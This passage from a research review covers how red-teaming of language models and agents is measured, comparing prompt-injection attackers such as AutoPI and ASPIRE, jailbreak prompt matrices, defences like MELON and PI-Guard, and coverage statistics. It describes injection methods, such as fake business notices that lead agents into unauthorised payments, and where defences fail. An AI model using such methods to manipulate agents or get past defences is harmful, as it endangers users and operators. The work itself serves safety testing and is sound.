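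The ranking reverses on IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark with 41 scenarios. In samples of eight successful attacks, PIMiner used 16.9 techniques on average, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner's attacks combine many techniques, with 5.2 labels each compared with 1.6 for AutoPI's. If each attack counted only for its main technique, no attacker could score more than eight. AutoPI also tried less of its list on IPI Arena, because its attacker model produced no usable text in 24% of its attempts. On AgentDojo, AutoPI trails PIMiner in samples of eight but leads in samples of 60 or more.

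The claim that AutoPI covers 25% to 400% more classes than its rivals against Claude Haiku 5.5 needs similar caution. AutoPI succeeded in five classes, while the others succeeded in four, two and one. Each attacker had only four to six successes, and four of AutoPI's six came from the fixed starting attack alone.

Damianakis and Psounis haven't run AutoPI with another taxonomy or trained a model on its attacks. They cite one training study in which adding generated attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. That result is a reason to want variety, but it doesn't show that a model trained on 31 PIAtlas techniques would be safer than one trained on 22.

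### Unique vulnerabilities in ASPIRE

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that chooses its own goals. It examines an agent's tools and the places where outside text can enter, then proposes tests. Each test combines a consequence (such as an unauthorised payment), an injection method (such as a fake business notice) and an environment (such as a transaction record). A test succeeds only if the consequence occurs and the record of the agent's actions links it to the planted text. Each combination that succeeds at least once counts as one unique vulnerability.

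Two language-model "experts" propose the tests. One explores new consequences and environments, and the other repairs and extends promising attacks. The researchers ran each expert alone, with the results described earlier, and then both together:

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

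Part of the gap between 24 and 81 vulnerabilities follows from the design. The exploit-only search could use only candidates from the initial examination of the agent. The explore expert is told to propose consequences that aren't yet on the list, and every new consequence that succeeds creates at least one new combination. The expert is also told to avoid synonyms, but a language model still decides what is new. The search with both experts can also run up to 16 tests a round, eight from each, so some of its gain might come from extra tests.

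The 96 vulnerabilities involve 43 consequences and 40 environments but only six injection methods. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues count 27 environments in total, so the number depends on how they divide them. The vulnerabilities could look like a few injection methods that work in many environments. A developer deciding which tools to restrict would care about the environments, whereas one training the model to recognise manipulation would care more about the injection methods.

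The choice of unit also changes which defence looks best. The researchers repeated the search with three defences. Spotlighting marks outside text as untrusted, MELON reruns the agent with the user's task masked to see whether it still takes the same actions, and PI-Guard is a model trained to detect injections.

| | No defence | Spotlighting | MELON | PI-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tests, AgentDojo | 52.4% | 45.9% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
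| Successful tests, AgentDyn | 37.8% | 36.3% | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| Unique vulnerabilities | 96 | 89 | 78 | 84 |
| Consequences | 43 | 40 | 37 | 38 |
| Injection methods | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

PI-Guard lowers the attack success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removes the most vulnerabilities, although it barely changes the success rate on AgentDojo. None of the defences reduces the number of injection methods that succeed. Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance variation between searches. The success rates also depend on which tests the system chooses, and the system chooses different tests when a defence blocks it.

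For the same reason, ASPIRE's success rate can't be compared directly with those of other attackers. Against Gemini-3.7-Flash, ASPIRE succeeded in up to 54.1% of attempts and three other attackers in at most 0.7%. But two of those three had to reach the benchmark's fixed goals through its fixed user requests, while ASPIRE wrote its own goals and requests and could settle on ones the agent handled badly.

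### Would the rankings survive relabelling?

A different labeller using the same categories would probably not change most of these results. The three labelling calls in *AutoPI* had an average overlap of 0.90 for techniques and 0.96 for classes, where 1 means identical labels. Iyer and colleagues' two models also agreed on most targets. Labels for exact types and sub-techniques are less reliable, which is a problem because AutoPI's lead is largest at that level.

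Using different categories could change the result much more. In Iyer and colleagues' matrix, every AgentDojo attack from all four attackers would fall under indirect injection, because it reaches the agent through a tool's output. That would leave at most two cells to fill, control of tools and private information. Each attacker broke hundreds of scenarios, so all four would probably fill both cells, and AutoPI's lead of 31 techniques to 22 would become a tie.

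ASPIRE's comparison is less fragile, but it could also reverse if we ignored the injection method and counted only pairs of consequence and environment. If the explore-only search used six methods, its 81 vulnerabilities could come from as few as 14 pairs, while the exploit-only search's 24 could come from 24 different pairs. A reversal is unlikely because the explore expert deliberately looks for new consequences and environments, but the totals alone don't rule it out.

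Most of the necessary data already exist. Damianakis and Psounis have released AutoPI's attacks, and Chang and colleagues have built an automatic labeller for their nine properties. Researchers could run the labeller on equal-sized samples of successful attacks from AutoPI and its rivals, then count the combinations of properties that only one attacker reached. The properties come from a different research group and weren't part of any attacker's instructions, so if AutoPI led on them, that would be much stronger evidence than another lead on PIAtlas.

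## Measuring how much of the attack space has been covered

Counting the techniques each attacker reached shows which attacker ranged most widely, but not how much of the attack space they all missed. To investigate that, testers can count the combinations of categories in their prompts, record what the prompts activate inside the target, or use the failures they have found to estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered.

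### Balance over a list of categories

The simplest goal is to give every category the same number of prompts. Public collections of harmful prompts are often very unbalanced. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset with 839 entries about drugs, only one of which mentions fentanyl.

Their tool, ASTRAL, crosses 14 risk categories with six writing styles (such as slang, role play and technical terms) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). That makes 420 combinations, and GPT-3.5 writes three prompts for each, or 1,260 in all. The measure is

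coverage = combinations with at least one prompt / all combinations.

ASTRAL's coverage measures how much of the attack space has been tried, and the tool reaches 100% by design, whatever the target does. One version reached full coverage on both Llama 2 and Mistral, but drew 21 unsafe responses from Llama 2 and 368 from Mistral.

Ugarte and colleagues found nearly twice as many unsafe responses with ASTRAL as with 1,260 prompts from an existing dataset. Balancing the risk categories can't explain the gain, because they balanced the dataset prompts too, taking 90 per category. The added styles and persuasion techniques may explain part of it, but ASTRAL's generator also had examples of prompts that had already worked on GPT-3.5, and one version searched recent news for material. Of the six styles, role play and technical terms drew the most unsafe responses. The five persuasion techniques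 showed no striking differences, although including them multiplied the number of combinations by five.

A full matrix can also contain prompts that do not test safety. Two of the paper's sample prompts ask how communities can prevent cruelty to animals and how to discipline a child without abuse. A helpful answer to either would be safe, but both prompts count towards coverage.

In January 2025 the same research group tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3-mini (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*). They sent it 10,080 prompts and confirmed 87 unsafe responses by hand. In the larger of their two test suites, every risk category received 450 prompts. The category of controversial topics and politics accounted for 29 of that suite's 55 confirmed failures. Its failure rate was 6.4%, compared with 0.4% for the other 13 categories together.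 Giving every category 450 prompts makes this comparison possible, since a suite with ten political prompts would probably have produced one political failure or none.

The coverage figure is less informative about the model itself. OpenAI's interface rejected 4,491 of the prompts (45%) as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and Arrieta and colleagues counted these as safe. That is reasonable for a test of the whole system, but if the filter stopped all 15 prompts for a combination, the matrix would show it as tried even though the model received none of them. If OpenAI removed or changed the filter, the results for the rejected prompts would no longer apply, and Arrieta and colleagues recommend rerunning those prompts in that case.

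The judge also made many errors. The researchers confirmed only 79 of the 122 responses it flagged as unsafe, and they found another eight failures among the 29 it marked "unknown". Nobody checked the responses it called safe, so the total of 87 failures is a minimum. Some of the human decisions also depended on culture. For example, the researchers note that a response defending civilian gun use would look different in Spain than in countries where gun ownership is common.

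### Covering pairs of values

Full matrices grow quickly. A fourth axis with ten languages would turn ASTRAL's 420 combinations into 4,200. Software testers often settle for a weaker standard called t-way coverage, which requires every combination of values of any t factors to appear in at least one test:

t-way coverage = t-factor combinations that appear in some test / all t-factor combinations.

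With t = 2 this is pairwise coverage, and a set of tests that reaches 100% is a covering array. Take three factors with two values each. There are eight full combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Risk category | Attack style | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | Role play | English |
| 2 | Fraud | Slang | Zulu |
| 3 | Self-harm | Role play | Zulu |
| 4 | Self-harm | Slang | English |

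There are three ways to choose two factors, and each choice has four pairs of values, so there are 12 pairs in total. Each test includes three pairs and no pair appears twice, so the four tests cover all 12. If the target fails whenever a prompt combines slang with Zulu, test 2 will find it. If it fails only on fraud in English slang, all four tests will pass, because none of them combines those three values. The four tests have 100% pairwise coverage but only 50% three-way coverage.

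ASTRAL's three axes contain 184 pairs of values from different axes. Covering them all takes at least 84 prompts, because each of the 14 × 6 pairs of category and style needs its own prompt, and 84 are enough if the persuasion techniques rotate through them. Adding ten languages as a fourth axis would raise the minimum only to 140, while the full matrix would need 4,200. ASTRAL offers this kind of reduction, but Ugarte and colleagues used all 420 combinations in their experiments.

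The guarantee assumes that one test is enough to show whether a pair causes a failure. That may hold for a program that always crashes when two settings are combined, but it is a poor assumption for a chatbot, where two fraud prompts in slang can have different outcomes. If 20% of such prompts succeed, one test misses the weakness 80% of the time, and ten tests still miss it 11% of the time. A team that can run 840 prompts therefore has to choose between running two for each of the 420 combinations and running ten for each row of an 84-row array.

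### Failures that reduced suites miss

Measuring what a reduced test suite misses requires running the full one. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. The study concerns accuracy under minor damage to the input rather than safety attacks, but it shows how coverage can be a poor guide to the failures a suite finds.

They damaged each image in five ways, such as blur, and each question in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. That gives 40 tests that damage only the image or only the question, and 400 that damage both. They ran these tests and the undamaged version for 1,500 questions on four open-weight models, which produced about 2.6 million responses.

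Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in the undamaged version and in all 40 single tests. Of those, 155 (29%) failed under at least one of the 400 combinations. The failures were easy to overlook in an average, because only 0.5% of the combined tests on these questions failed. Wan and Wang therefore count questions instead of tests, using two measures:

discovery = vulnerable questions that the suite finds / all vulnerable questions

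residual failure = questions that pass the suite but fail elsewhere / all questions that pass the suite.

Testing only the strongest damage takes just 25 combinations, but it misses many failures. The reported figures for Qwen2.5-VL imply that it finds 92 of the 155 vulnerable questions. Of the 448 questions that pass, 63 (14%) fail under other combinations in the full set. Many of these missed failures occurred when one kind of damage was slightly below full strength. Each strength level damages the input in a different place or direction, so the strongest version doesn't include the weaker ones. Red-teamers who test only the most extreme form of a style could miss failures in the same way.

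Wan and Wang then compared methods of choosing 25 combinations. One was a pairwise array over four factors: the type and strength of image damage, and the type and strength of text damage. The table shows discovery for each method.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array, average of 64 designs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
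| Combinations that other models failed most | 80% | 80% |

The array was better than random choice but worse than either method that used some idea of where failures occur. All 64 arrays had 25 tests and 100% pairwise coverage, yet discovery for Qwen2.5-VL ranged from 41% to 61%, so two suites with the same coverage score can differ by 20 percentage points in discovery.

Run-to-run noise explains little of the gap. When the researchers reran tests that the Qwen models had failed, the models failed about 90% of them again, but they failed fewer than 1% of the matched tests they had previously passed. The researchers also checked 71 failures by hand and judged 57 valid after settling disputes over wording and reference answers.

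Other models' results were useful for choosing tests, which supports Hamlet and Taylor's advice to test more where there is reason to suspect a problem. They may be less useful for adversarial prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues' attacks on Mistral 7B almost never worked on Llama 2-chat 7B, although both models could still be weak on the same combinations of category and style even when individual prompts don't transfer. A safety team could test this by running a full matrix of ASTRAL's size on several models, then using the stored results to check what different reduced suites would have found.

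### Neuron coverage

Category counts describe the prompts, so they can't show whether two prompts have different effects on the target. With access to the model's internals, testers can measure some of those effects. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs. A neural network has no comparable branches, so researchers count neurons, the small units that each compute a number from the input. Neuron coverage is

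NC = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test / all neurons.

In a network with ten neurons, if one prompt activates neurons 1 to 4 and another activates neurons 3 to 6, the pair has 60% coverage.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined which measures of this type work on language models. Some are impractical because they need each neuron's normal range over all the training data, and storing internal states for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. The practical ones include neuron coverage itself and measures based on the most active neurons in each layer. Ordinary and jailbreak queries produced clearly different coverage, which Zhou and colleagues used to tell them apart with 93.6% accuracy on average.

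That result makes neuron activity a promising signal for detecting attacks, but it doesn't show that a test suite with higher coverage finds more failures. Requests for a cake recipe, a sonnet and an explanation of tax law may activate many neurons that a set of fraud prompts leaves inactive, without testing the model's refusals. Wan and Wang cite earlier work on neural networks in which higher neuron coverage wasn't associated with better fault detection.

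Neuron coverage can also saturate. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, found that an ordinary set of harmful prompts already activated about 99% or more of the neurons in each of three language models. Adding more tests after that can hardly raise the score.

### RACC step by step

Wei and colleagues try to solve these problems by measuring only the internal activity that relates to harmful requests. Their method, RACC, works as follows:

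1. Collect 100 harmful prompts, balanced over the risk categories of interest. These are the calibration set.
2. Run them through the target and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. RACC uses four middle layers and averages the final scores over them.
3. Apply principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which these states vary most. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a safety concept.
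4. Run the test suite and measure how far each prompt's hidden state lies along each direction.
5. Compute six coverage scores from those measurements.

If h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ is the average over the calibration set and v(j) is direction j, the measurement in step 4 is

f(j, x) = v(j) · (h(x) − μ).

The six scores are all shares between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it counts |
|---|---|
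| Safety feature coverage | Directions on which at least one prompt exceeds a threshold |
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Intervals reached, after dividing each direction's range into ten |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters of calibration prompts, out of 32, that at least one test prompt falls into |
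| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with at least one test prompt far from the centre |

Pairwise concept coverage is similar to two-way coverage, but it uses directions in the model instead of factors that a tester listed. With 64 directions, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. A prompt that activates 24 directions covers 276 of these pairs.

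To test the scores, Wei and colleagues started with a base suite of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts of one type at a time. The table shows the average percentage increase in the six RACC scores and in five neuron-level measures, for three models with about 7 billion parameters each. SorryBench and ORBench are two collections of harmful prompts.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
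|---|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases of prompts already in the suite | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The neuron-level measures rose most for harmless prompts, which are useless for safety testing. When harmless prompts replaced some of the harmful ones, those measures still rose by 17% and 30%, while RACC's scores fell by 5% and 10%. A team that optimised for neuron-level coverage could therefore raise its score by swapping harmful prompts for harmless ones, which would make its safety tests worse.

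There is weaker evidence that jailbreaks raise RACC scores more than ordinary harmful prompts do. On SorryBench the difference is only about two percentage points, and for Vicuna, one of the three models, the two gains are practically equal (7.63% and 7.62%). Wei and colleagues also varied the thresholds and other settings on Vicuna. They describe the jailbreak gains as consistently larger for three of the scores, but their figures mostly show the opposite. With the default settings on SorryBench, jailbreaks produced the smaller gain on five of the six scores. RACC seems much better at screening out irrelevant prompts than at distinguishing a strong attack from a plain harmful request.

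It may still help testers choose from a large pool. In another experiment, 70% of the candidate attacks had failed. Selecting half the batches with RACC's scores gave 110 to 115 successful attacks on average and covered 37 or 38 risk categories, compared with 89 attacks and 33 categories for the neuron-level measures.

### What RACC can't measure

The calibration set determines which harms RACC counts. Wei and colleagues built calibration sets from only two risk categories and scored test suites of 100 prompts each. A suite that shared one category with the calibration set scored 10% lower than a suite that shared both, and a suite that shared neither scored 25% lower. They present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. But it also means that a suite about harms missing from the calibration set will score lower than one limited to harms in the set.

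The directions also seem to reflect topics more than styles of attack. Wei and colleagues interpret five of them as deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. As with text embeddings, a suite that applied one role-play trick to every topic might therefore score well.

Scores for different models aren't comparable either, because each model has its own directions and its own scale of activity. With the same threshold and collection, the base suite activated 53% of the directions in Vicuna, 49% in Llama 2 and 99% in Qwen 2.5, but this doesn't mean that it tested Qwen twice as thoroughly. The score is more useful for comparing test suites on one model.

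RACC requires the target model's hidden states, which outside testers can't get through an ordinary commercial interface. Developers can compute them for their own models, and anyone can compute them for open-weight models. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on frontier models.

### Kinds of failure as species

The measures so far need a list of categories, neurons or directions as the denominator. Ecologists work without such a list when they collect insects in a rainforest and estimate how many species they haven't caught. Böhme's *STADS* framework applies their methods to software testing. In red-teaming, each successful attack would be an individual and each kind of failure a species.

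Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, sets out the main formulas. Let n be the number of successful attacks, S the number of kinds among them, f1 the number of kinds that appeared exactly once and f2 the number that appeared exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next success is a new kind ≈ f1 / n.

To see why, we can set aside one of the n successes and check whether its kind appears among the rest. It won't if that kind appeared only once. Doing this for each success in turn gives f1 "new" kinds in n trials.

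The Chao1 estimate of the total number of kinds, including those not yet seen, is

total ≈ S + f1² / (2 · f2),

or S + f1 · (f1 − 1) / 2 if f2 is zero. Suppose 500 successes contain 40 kinds, of which ten appeared once and five appeared twice. Then the estimated total is 40 + 100 / 10 = 50, and the chance that the next success is a new kind is 10 / 500 = 2%.

The testers have found about 80% of the kinds, but those kinds account for about 98% of this attacker's successes. A report could call either figure "coverage". The 98% is more relevant to how often something new will turn up, and the 80% to how many separate problems remain to be fixed.

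A further formula predicts what more testing would find. If f0 is the estimated number of unseen kinds (ten in the example), then m more successes should reveal about

f0 · [1 − (1 − f1 / (n · f0 + f1))^m]

new ones. Another 500 successes should therefore reveal about six of the missing ten. A team can weigh that against the cost of the extra attacks. Böhme cites advice from ecology not to predict beyond twice the current sample, which is exactly the limit reached here.

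Böhme demonstrates the method on an image-processing program that AFL, an automated tester, ran for a week, with each path through the program counted as a species. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice, so Chao1 gives a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low, but both were close enough to help someone decide whether to continue. Across tests on six programs, Böhme reports reasonably low bias and high precision overall. Those programs differ greatly from language models, so the method needs to be tested on language models before anyone relies on it for red-teaming.

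### The same successes under different labels

Instead of a list of all possible kinds of failure, these formulas use a rule for deciding when two failures are the same kind, and their results depend heavily on that rule. Suppose two people label the same 500 successful attacks. One uses broad labels such as "fraud by role play" and finds 25 kinds that appear only once. The other also separates the attacks by the role and the type of fraud, and finds 100 kinds that appear only once.

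| Labels | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next success is a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 25 | 25 / 500 = 5% |
| Fine | 100 | 100 / 500 = 20% |

Neither estimate is wrong, because the next success might well be a familiar kind of fraud with an unfamiliar role, which is new to the second person but not to the first. Splitting labels can never lower the Good–Turing estimate, because an attack that is alone under a broad label is still alone under a finer one. The estimate ranges from 0% with a single label for everything to 100% with a separate label for every attack.

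A team could therefore reach almost any coverage figure by making its labels broader or narrower. To make the figure useful, the team should fix the labels before testing, or publish the estimate at two or three levels of detail. The level of detail should match a decision the team has to make. If one repair would fix every kind of role-play fraud, broad labels are detailed enough.

Labelling errors matter more here than in an ordinary success rate, because the formulas depend on the rarest labels. In the example with 40 kinds, suppose a labeller mistakenly gives ten of the 500 attacks, all from common kinds, a new label each. This 2% error rate raises S from 40 to 50 and f1 from 10 to 20, so Chao1 rises from 50 kinds to 50 + 400 / 10 = 90. Checking by hand the attacks whose labels appear only once or twice is therefore a good use of limited time.

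Failures that the judge can't recognise don't enter the count. If the judge never flags harmful answers in Amharic, the estimated number of unseen kinds of failure will be too low, however carefully people label the rest. Böhme makes the same point about software, where the statistical guarantees hold only for faults that the checking tool can detect.

### Why adaptive search breaks the estimates

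Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt without violating this assumption, as long as the probability of each answer stays fixed, but memory from earlier conversations can violate it because one test can then affect the next. Böhme recommends restoring the same starting state before each test.

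The estimate is harder to use with an adaptive attacker, because a search that reworks its best attacks can look complete when it isn't. Suppose the attacker begins with random attacks and has 500 successes, 25 of which are the only example of their kind. The estimated chance of a new kind is 25/500, or 5%. The attacker then rewords each of those 25 attacks once, and every new version succeeds. Now there are 525 successes and no kind appears only once, so the estimate falls to zero, although the attacker hasn't tried any new kind of attack.

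Searches that discard repeats cause the opposite error. A grid archive with all 100 cells filled holds one attack per cell. If each cell counts as a kind, every kind appears exactly once, so Good–Turing gives a 100% chance that the next success will be of a new kind, and Chao1 estimates a total of 5,050 kinds when only 100 are possible. Both formulas need a record of every success, including those the archive rejected.

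The attacker may also learn something partway through that changes its later attacks. In Böhme's example, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and the formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. It actually reached 83.3%, because AFL had found inputs that reached a new part of the program. A language-model attacker that discovers a new trick could produce a similar jump just after the estimates had seemed to justify stopping.

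One remedy is to set aside part of the budget for attacks that don't use feedback. The testers keep the attacker model and its instructions the same, start every attempt from scratch, and apply the formulas only to the successes from these attempts. The estimate then covers only the successful attacks that this model could write with those instructions, just as Böhme's figures apply only to inputs that AFL could generate.

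For an adaptive attacker, testers can treat a whole run as one draw. Attempts within a run depend on each other, but separate runs are independent if each starts from scratch with the same settings and no shared notes. Suppose a team completes 20 such runs and finds 12 kinds of failure that each appeared in only one run. The next run should find about 12 / 20 = 0.6 new kinds, by the same reasoning as for Good–Turing. This also works when one attack belongs to several kinds, as most prompt injections do under PIAtlas. The drawback is that each draw requires a full run.

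## Choosing and testing a set of descriptors

A coverage figure is useful only if its categories suit the decision it will inform. The procedure below is one way to choose and test those categories. Experiments support some of the steps, while others rest only on arithmetic or argument.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide what the results are for | Mostly reasoning, with some evidence on training data |
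| 2. Make each axis answer one question | Reasoning, and audits of lists that mix several questions |
| 3. Check that independent raters agree on the labels | Evidence from labelling studies |
| 4. Check that failure rates differ between cells and are similar within them | Evidence from software testing, little from red-teaming |
| 5. Check that the attacker can reach the cells | Evidence from two prompt-injection studies |
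| 6. Keep a place for attacks that fit nowhere | Reasoning |
| 7. Set the grain by the budget | Arithmetic |
| 8. Compare the results with a search that used other categories | Reasoning, with partial examples from robotics and sound synthesis |

### Start from the use

A team deciding whether to release a system needs to know if it still causes any harm serious enough to delay the release. The team should choose axes based on those harms and on who will use the system, so risk category and language will often matter more than attack style. Feffer and colleagues warn that an exercise can't certify that a system is free of harms the instructions didn't name. If the instructions leave out medical advice, for example, finding no failures doesn't justify releasing a health chatbot.

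Training data needs axes that describe how attacks work, because a model trained on a thousand versions of one trick may learn to recognise only that trick. *AutoPI* cites jailbreak research by Dabas and colleagues in which models resisted unseen attacks better when a training set of the same size covered more attack skills. It also cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which training the model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. That gap concerned how the text reached the model, which PIAtlas deliberately leaves out. A training set covering all 34 of its techniques could therefore have the same gap, and an axis for delivery would help prevent it.

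To compare models, we need labels that stay the same whichever model receives the attack. Chang and colleagues therefore label attacks by their intended effect. An injection written to leave the user's task intact keeps that label even if a weak model fails the task. If the label followed the outcome, the same text would count towards one cell for a strong model and another for a weak one. A release decision, however, depends more on what the attack actually did.

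A team with all three purposes can run one search using the axes that matter most and add the other labels afterwards, provided it keeps the full text of every attack and response. But labelling afterwards can't supply attacks that the search never tried.

### One question per axis

A simple check is to write the same request once for each value of an axis, changing nothing else. Damianakis and Psounis do this for all six PIAtlas classes with a request for an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. Chang and colleagues wrote 512 examples by hand, one for each combination of their nine properties. If changing one axis keeps forcing a change in another, as strategy and encoding did with prompt length in Mitra's search, the grid has fewer usable cells than it appears to have.

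Some dependence between descriptors is acceptable. Two of Chang and colleagues' properties are linked, because an injection that takes effect only when the user asks about invoices will always be on the user's topic when it acts. Chang and colleagues keep both because each affects which defences work.

Borderline cases need written rules. "You are a police chief" and "I am a police chief" look alike, but PIAtlas puts a role given to the model under scenario framing and a role claimed by the writer under social engineering. Without such a rule, people sorting prompts into "role play" and "authority" would probably label the same prompt differently.

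It also helps to check for values that apply to nearly every attack. Damianakis and Psounis found instruction manipulation in 99% of their hand-picked attack templates. A cell for that class would contain almost all of them, so any useful distinction has to come from the techniques within the class.

### Agreement between raters

Two people should label the same finished attacks separately, without knowing which category the attacker was aiming for. The plain percentage of matching labels can flatter an axis. Suppose 90% of attacks are fraud and both raters assign "fraud" to 90% of the texts at random. They will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

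kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters agree on 85% of the texts, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

For PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis compared a language model's labels with the first author's on 300 texts. The F1 score, which falls with both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Both scores are high, but the first author had helped write the definitions, and one class applies to nearly every text, which makes a high score for classes easier to reach. Having two outsiders label the texts from the written rules would be a harder test.

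*AutoPI* also checks labels at the finest level, that of sub-techniques. About 89% of the labels from a single call to the labelling model were correct, and the call found 87% of the labels it should have. To make the reference labels, one author settled the 120 cases where trial calls had disagreed, so errors that all the trial calls shared may have gone unnoticed.

Disagreement often points to a missing rule. In Chang and colleagues' work, models had trouble deciding whether an injection was on the user's topic, partly because "topic" can be broad or narrow. They treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but a travel company might reasonably treat them as one.

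Errors on separate axes multiply. If raters label the risk category correctly 80% of the time and the attack style correctly 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, they put

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

of attacks in the right cell. A third axis with the same accuracy lowers this to 51%. To get 90% of attacks into the right cell with three axes, each axis would need about 96.5% accuracy. If the errors aren't independent, the figure for two axes can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how often both labels are wrong for the same attack.

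Misclassification distorts rare cells most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks belong in a certain cell. At 64% accuracy, about 13 of them end up there. If just 1% of the other 980 end up there too, about ten of the cell's 23 attacks, or more than 40%, don't belong. Anyone who plans to act on a rare cell should read the attacks in it first.

### Failure rates between and within cells

An axis helps direct a search if failures are more common at some of its values than at others. A small pilot can easily show such differences where none exist. Suppose all 420 cells of a grid have a true failure rate of 5% and each gets 12 attempts. By chance, about 50 cells will show two or more failures and about 227 will show none. Someone could easily mistake those 50 cells for weak spots.

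Comparing whole values of an axis, such as all slang prompts with all role-play prompts, is safer because each value then has far more attempts. The team should also write a second, separate batch of attacks and check whether the same values come out worst. If a pilot shows little difference between persuasion techniques, as in the ASTRAL experiments, the team could remove persuasion from the grid and rotate the techniques among the attacks in each remaining cell. The team would still try all five techniques, and would still have the labels if a difference appeared later.

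An axis can be worth keeping even if failure rates are equal across it. Two kinds of failure may be equally common but need different repairs, or a regulator may want separate results for each. The software-testing results concern only how to allocate tests to find failures.

Similarity within a cell matters because a few attacks have to represent the rest, and some evidence suggests they often can't. Damianakis and Psounis clustered attack templates by their embeddings. Pairs with identical technique labels fell into the same cluster 98% of the time when both templates came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time when they came from different benchmarks. The rate for random pairs was 15%. Embedding distance doesn't directly measure differences in how the target responds, but ten attacks from one source are still a poor sample of a cell. Testing attacks from several sources and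 reporting a separate failure rate for each would show whether failure rates depend on the label or the source.

### Cells the attacker can reach

Chang and colleagues generated new versions of 40 AgentDojo cases, asking for attacks that were conditional, related to the user's topic and aimed only at changing content. Their automatic labeller accepted 35 on the first try and the other five within three tries. None of the original cases succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, but 17.5% of the new ones did. With the MELON defence, 20% of the new cases succeeded, and with CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data, 2.5% did.

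This shows that the requested combination was reachable and worth testing on that system. It is weaker evidence about other cells, because the researchers chose properties that AgentDojo already supported. The labeller also used the same definitions as the generator, so the two could share a misunderstanding.

A team can run a similar check by asking its attacker for 20 attacks in each category and having someone label them without seeing the requested category. If only a quarter fit the category requested, 12 attempts at a category include about three that test it, and the chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time drops from 46% to 14%.

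Some cells are impossible to fill. For example, an attack can't plant a rule in an agent's lasting memory if the agent has none, so that cell shouldn't count in the denominator. But if the attacker fails to write a suitable attack, the cell should stay in the denominator as untested.

### Attacks that fit nowhere

Raters need a label for attacks that fit none of the categories, or they will force these attacks into the nearest one. They need a separate label for attacks they can't classify because a fact is missing. Chang and colleagues use "insufficient information", for example when a benchmark doesn't specify whether the agent's system trusts the source of a document.

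In a search that stores one attack per cell, an "other" cell with the same limit would keep only one of the unrelated new attacks it is meant to collect. The search should store every successful attack that falls in that cell, and someone should read them regularly.

Damianakis and Psounis give rules for turning such finds into a new class. The attack must work in a way that no existing class covers and that can't be treated as a technique within one. It must appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and it must require a different kind of defence. Waiting for three sources makes sense for a shared standard, but would be slow for a team that has just found a weakness in its own product. The team could add a provisional category once similar attacks appear in separate runs, and merge it later if it proves redundant.

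### Setting the grain by the budget

With 5,000 attempts, each of ASTRAL's 420 cells (14 × 6 × 5) gets about 12. Adding ten languages as a fourth axis makes 4,200 cells, with about 1.2 attempts each. If the target's true failure rate were 5% in every cell, the expected number of failures would be 250 with either grid. But the chance of seeing at least one failure in a given cell would fall from about 46% to about 6%, so failures would appear in about 190 of the 420 cells and about 250 of the 4,200.

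Finding no failures in a cell is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe there. Even after 12 unsuccessful attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit for the model's failure rate in that cell is about 22%.

We can also start from the failure rate we want to detect and calculate how many cells we can afford:

| Failure rate to detect | Attempts per cell for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cells that 5,000 attempts can fill |
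|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 357 |
| 5% | 59 | 84 |
| 1% | 299 | 16 |

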